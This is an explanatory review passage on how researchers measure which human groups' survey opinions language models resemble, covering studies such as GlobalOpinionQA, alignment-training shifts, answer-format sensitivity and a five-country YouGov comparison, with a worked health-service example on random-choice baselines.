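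*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to other countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. The paper used a different measure, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the options.

An Anthropic model's answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't make its answers most like those of speakers of those languages. The model's answers to a given question also varied far less than people's did. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave a strong economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians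 chose it.

### Changes during alignment training

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared openly available models before and after alignment training, using 245 questions that people in seven countries had answered. After training, the models' answers were closer to American opinions relative to Jordanian, Chinese and Nigerian ones. For example, Llama 2 initially agreed with Nigerians 2.5 percentage points more than with Americans, but its chat version agreed with Americans 3.5 points more than with Nigerians. Agreement with Americans relative to Germans or Australians didn't change significantly.

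The researchers also tested models on different dialects of English. They gave each model transcripts of conversations in which one person gave hints and another guessed a secret word, and the model had to identify the word. Accuracy differed between American, Indian and Nigerian speakers by about one percentage point before alignment training and by as much as 17.1 points afterwards.

Most of this gap appeared while the models were learning to imitate example responses, before any training on preferences. At that stage, one Mistral model improved by 29.3 points on American English, 20.3 on Nigerian English and 15.2 on Indian English. A developer who wants a chatbot to understand Nigerian users may therefore need to examine the example responses it was trained on before examining who its raters were.

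### Answers that depend on the format

A similarity score means little if the model's answers don't depend on what the options say. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from an American census survey. All the models favoured whichever option was labelled A. When the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, models without instruction or feedback training spread their answers almost evenly, whatever the question. The answers of models with such training varied more, but even GPT-4's answers were closer to the American public's than to an even spread on only six questions.

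Both problems could affect the health service's question. If the model's 50%, 40% and 10% depend only on the position of the options, reversing the options would give "not at all" 50% and "a lot" 10%. The similarity score would fall to 0.725 for younger patients and rise to 0.90 for older ones, so the model would now seem to resemble the older group.

Averaging the two orders gives 30%, 40% and 30%, with scores of 0.925 for younger patients and 0.70 for older ones. The model again seems to resemble younger patients only because their answers are more evenly spread. A model that picked answers at random would get the same two scores.

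Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in opinion surveys too, including those behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. Models without feedback training had seemed to best represent the groups with the most evenly spread answers, such as moderates and people on low incomes. People over 65, whom all the models had seemed to represent poorly, had the least evenly spread answers of any age group. Santurkar and colleagues had repeated their analysis with the options in different orders, but this doesn't remove the advantage of groups whose opinions are evenly divided. Three large chat models didn't fit the pattern when the options stayed in their original order, so the pattern may not explain every result.

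Jo's experiment with a small Llama model gives further reason for caution. Scaling the model's confidence by the same factor on every question reduced its average distance from the public's answers from 0.22 to 0.17. That is more than half the improvement Jo got by training the model on survey answers, even though the scaling added no information about any particular question. The country shifts that Ryan and colleagues measured could also partly reflect a change in how evenly the models spread their answers.

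More capable models are also sensitive to format. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the answer scale, or asked for an option's text instead of its number. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

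The answer options offered to a model also affect the results. An earlier study reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences when they used a four-point scale with no midpoint, but when they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

They also tested whether a few cultural values predict the rest. Grouping countries by one or two of six value dimensions matched the grouping by all six at a rate close to chance. This was true of both people's and models' answers, so it is a reason to distrust narrow surveys of either.

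A model's multiple-choice answers may also differ from what it writes in normal use. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model on 62 political statements. On 19 of them, GPT-3.5 usually agreed in a multiple-choice test but usually disagreed when asked to write something like a blog post. The Mistral model did the same on 23. Neither model went from disagreeing in the multiple-choice test to agreeing in its writing on any statement, which suggests that the multiple-choice format encouraged agreement.

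The open-ended answers weren't fully stable either. Rewording the request led GPT-3.5 to take contradictory positions on 13 statements and Mistral on 10. People's survey answers also depend on wording, but Röttger and colleagues consider the models' instability much more extreme. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) summarises a 2025 comparison in which Shen and colleagues tried three common ways of measuring a model's values and found only a weak correlation with its behaviour.

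### Comparing ordinary replies with people's choices

One response to these criticisms is to compare models' replies to ordinary requests with the replies that people prefer. Zhang and colleagues did this with their YouGov survey of 15,000 adults in five countries. For each prompt, participants chose between a Llama model's default reply and three others from the same model, such as one traditional, one secular and one balanced. The 21 models wrote their own replies to the same prompts.

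The researchers gave participants 1 point for choosing a secular reply, 0.5 for a balanced one and 0 for a traditional one, then averaged each person's points. They did the same for autonomy against economic and physical security. For the models, a judge based on GPT-4o classified each response by which side of the balanced reply it fell on. The judge had correctly classified 80–91% of the prepared replies, depending on the language and the values.

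Zhang and colleagues then counted the people whose score on each of the two scales was at least as high as the lowest model score on that scale. When the models replied in English, only 41% of people met this condition. The other 59% were more traditional than every model, more concerned with security than every model, or both.

The evidence for the direction of the models' bias is fairly convincing, because nearly all of the 21 models leaned the same way in English. They leaned less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards tradition and security. But the 41% is a poor estimate of how many people the models suit.

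The main analysis leaves out every case in which someone chose the default Llama reply, which happened 35% of the time in India and 61% in the United States, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues had a good reason for this, because the default reply usually favoured secular values or autonomy, so those values would have had two of the four options. But the exclusion also removes many cases in which people liked what a model normally writes. When the researchers included them, people's scores moved towards autonomy, although a significant share in every country still leaned towards security.

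The exclusion also leaves little data per person. Each participant saw 20 prompts, about 14 of them on these two scales, and chose the default reply about half the time, which leaves three or four choices per scale. If people had picked at random among the three prepared replies, 38–40% would have averaged at least 0.5 on both scales. The models' scores were almost all above 0.5, so if the lowest were just below it, random choices would produce a figure close to 41%. Participants probably didn't choose at random, but some of the apparent variety in their values must be noise. Comparing each person's choices on two halves of the prompts would show how much.

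The judge may also have exaggerated the models' bias. It recorded a tie only when reversing the order of the two replies changed its verdict but not its confidence. A reply only slightly more secular than the balanced one would therefore usually score a full point.

### Testing the measurement first

Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their plans in advance and try to overturn their own results. They don't conclude that survey comparisons are fundamentally invalid. Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting claims to the setting tested, such as how a model writes opinion pieces, instead of describing the model's values in general.

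Later work supports the broad finding but not precise rankings. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) again found that models' answers resembled those of Western countries that value self-expression. However, changing the tone of the prompt could move a model by up to 2.4 units on a standard map of cultural values, a shift comparable to the distance between countries. The paper proposes a reliability check to carry out before treating a model's position as a cultural trait. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) recommends letting a model reason before it answers, collecting dozens of answers to each question and using several measures of similarity.

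The health service could ask its question in several wordings, with the options in every order and with a neutral option. It should also calculate the score of a model that picks at random. Such a model scores 0.925 with younger patients, so the same score from a real model would not be evidence that it shares their views. If a real model stayed closer to one group in nearly every version of the question and scored clearly higher than random picking, the resemblance would be worth investigating.

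### Resemblance and the source of the feedback

Even if a model reliably resembles a group, that doesn't show where its feedback came from. OpenAI's feedback-trained models resembled graduates, who made up most of InstructGPT's raters, and poorly matched people over 65, who were almost absent from that panel. We would expect this pattern if raters had passed on their opinions. But Santurkar and colleagues warn that the pattern doesn't show their method can identify the raters, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed the data or the raters behind its commercial models. The models without feedback training also matched people over 65 poorly, so the raters can't be the whole explanation.

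Anthropic's results may also have causes other than the choice of raters. Durmus and colleagues tested a model whose feedback came mainly from North Americans, and its answers were close to American opinions. But they found that the amount of feedback training had no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. Its initial training text was mostly in English, which could also have moved its answers towards American opinions.

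Some models have moved towards American opinions without direct human feedback. Three of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues studied learned from GPT-4's preferences instead of people's. The reward model behind one of these, Starling, ranked about 20 countries in nearly the same order as Americans had in a 2017 Gallup poll (correlation 0.93). GPT-4 could have acquired this preference from its own raters or from the text it was trained on, and we can't tell which from the ranking alone.

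The Starling chatbot's ranking, however, stayed close to that of the Mistral model it was built from and didn't shift to match its reward model's. Ryan and colleagues suggest that feedback has little effect on subjects that the training prompts don't cover. Raters could therefore have strong views about other countries without passing them on to the chatbot.

Raters who follow a company's policy may also teach a model views they don't hold. By contrast, training on survey answers made Jo's model resemble the public, although the people surveyed had never rated a response.

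To isolate the raters' influence, a researcher would have to survey copies of one model that differ only in whose ratings trained them. Ali and colleagues trained models of roughly this kind but measured qualities such as toxicity, not political or moral opinions. Without such an experiment, a survey comparison can suggest which groups a developer should recruit to test its chatbot, but it can't identify whose ratings trained it.
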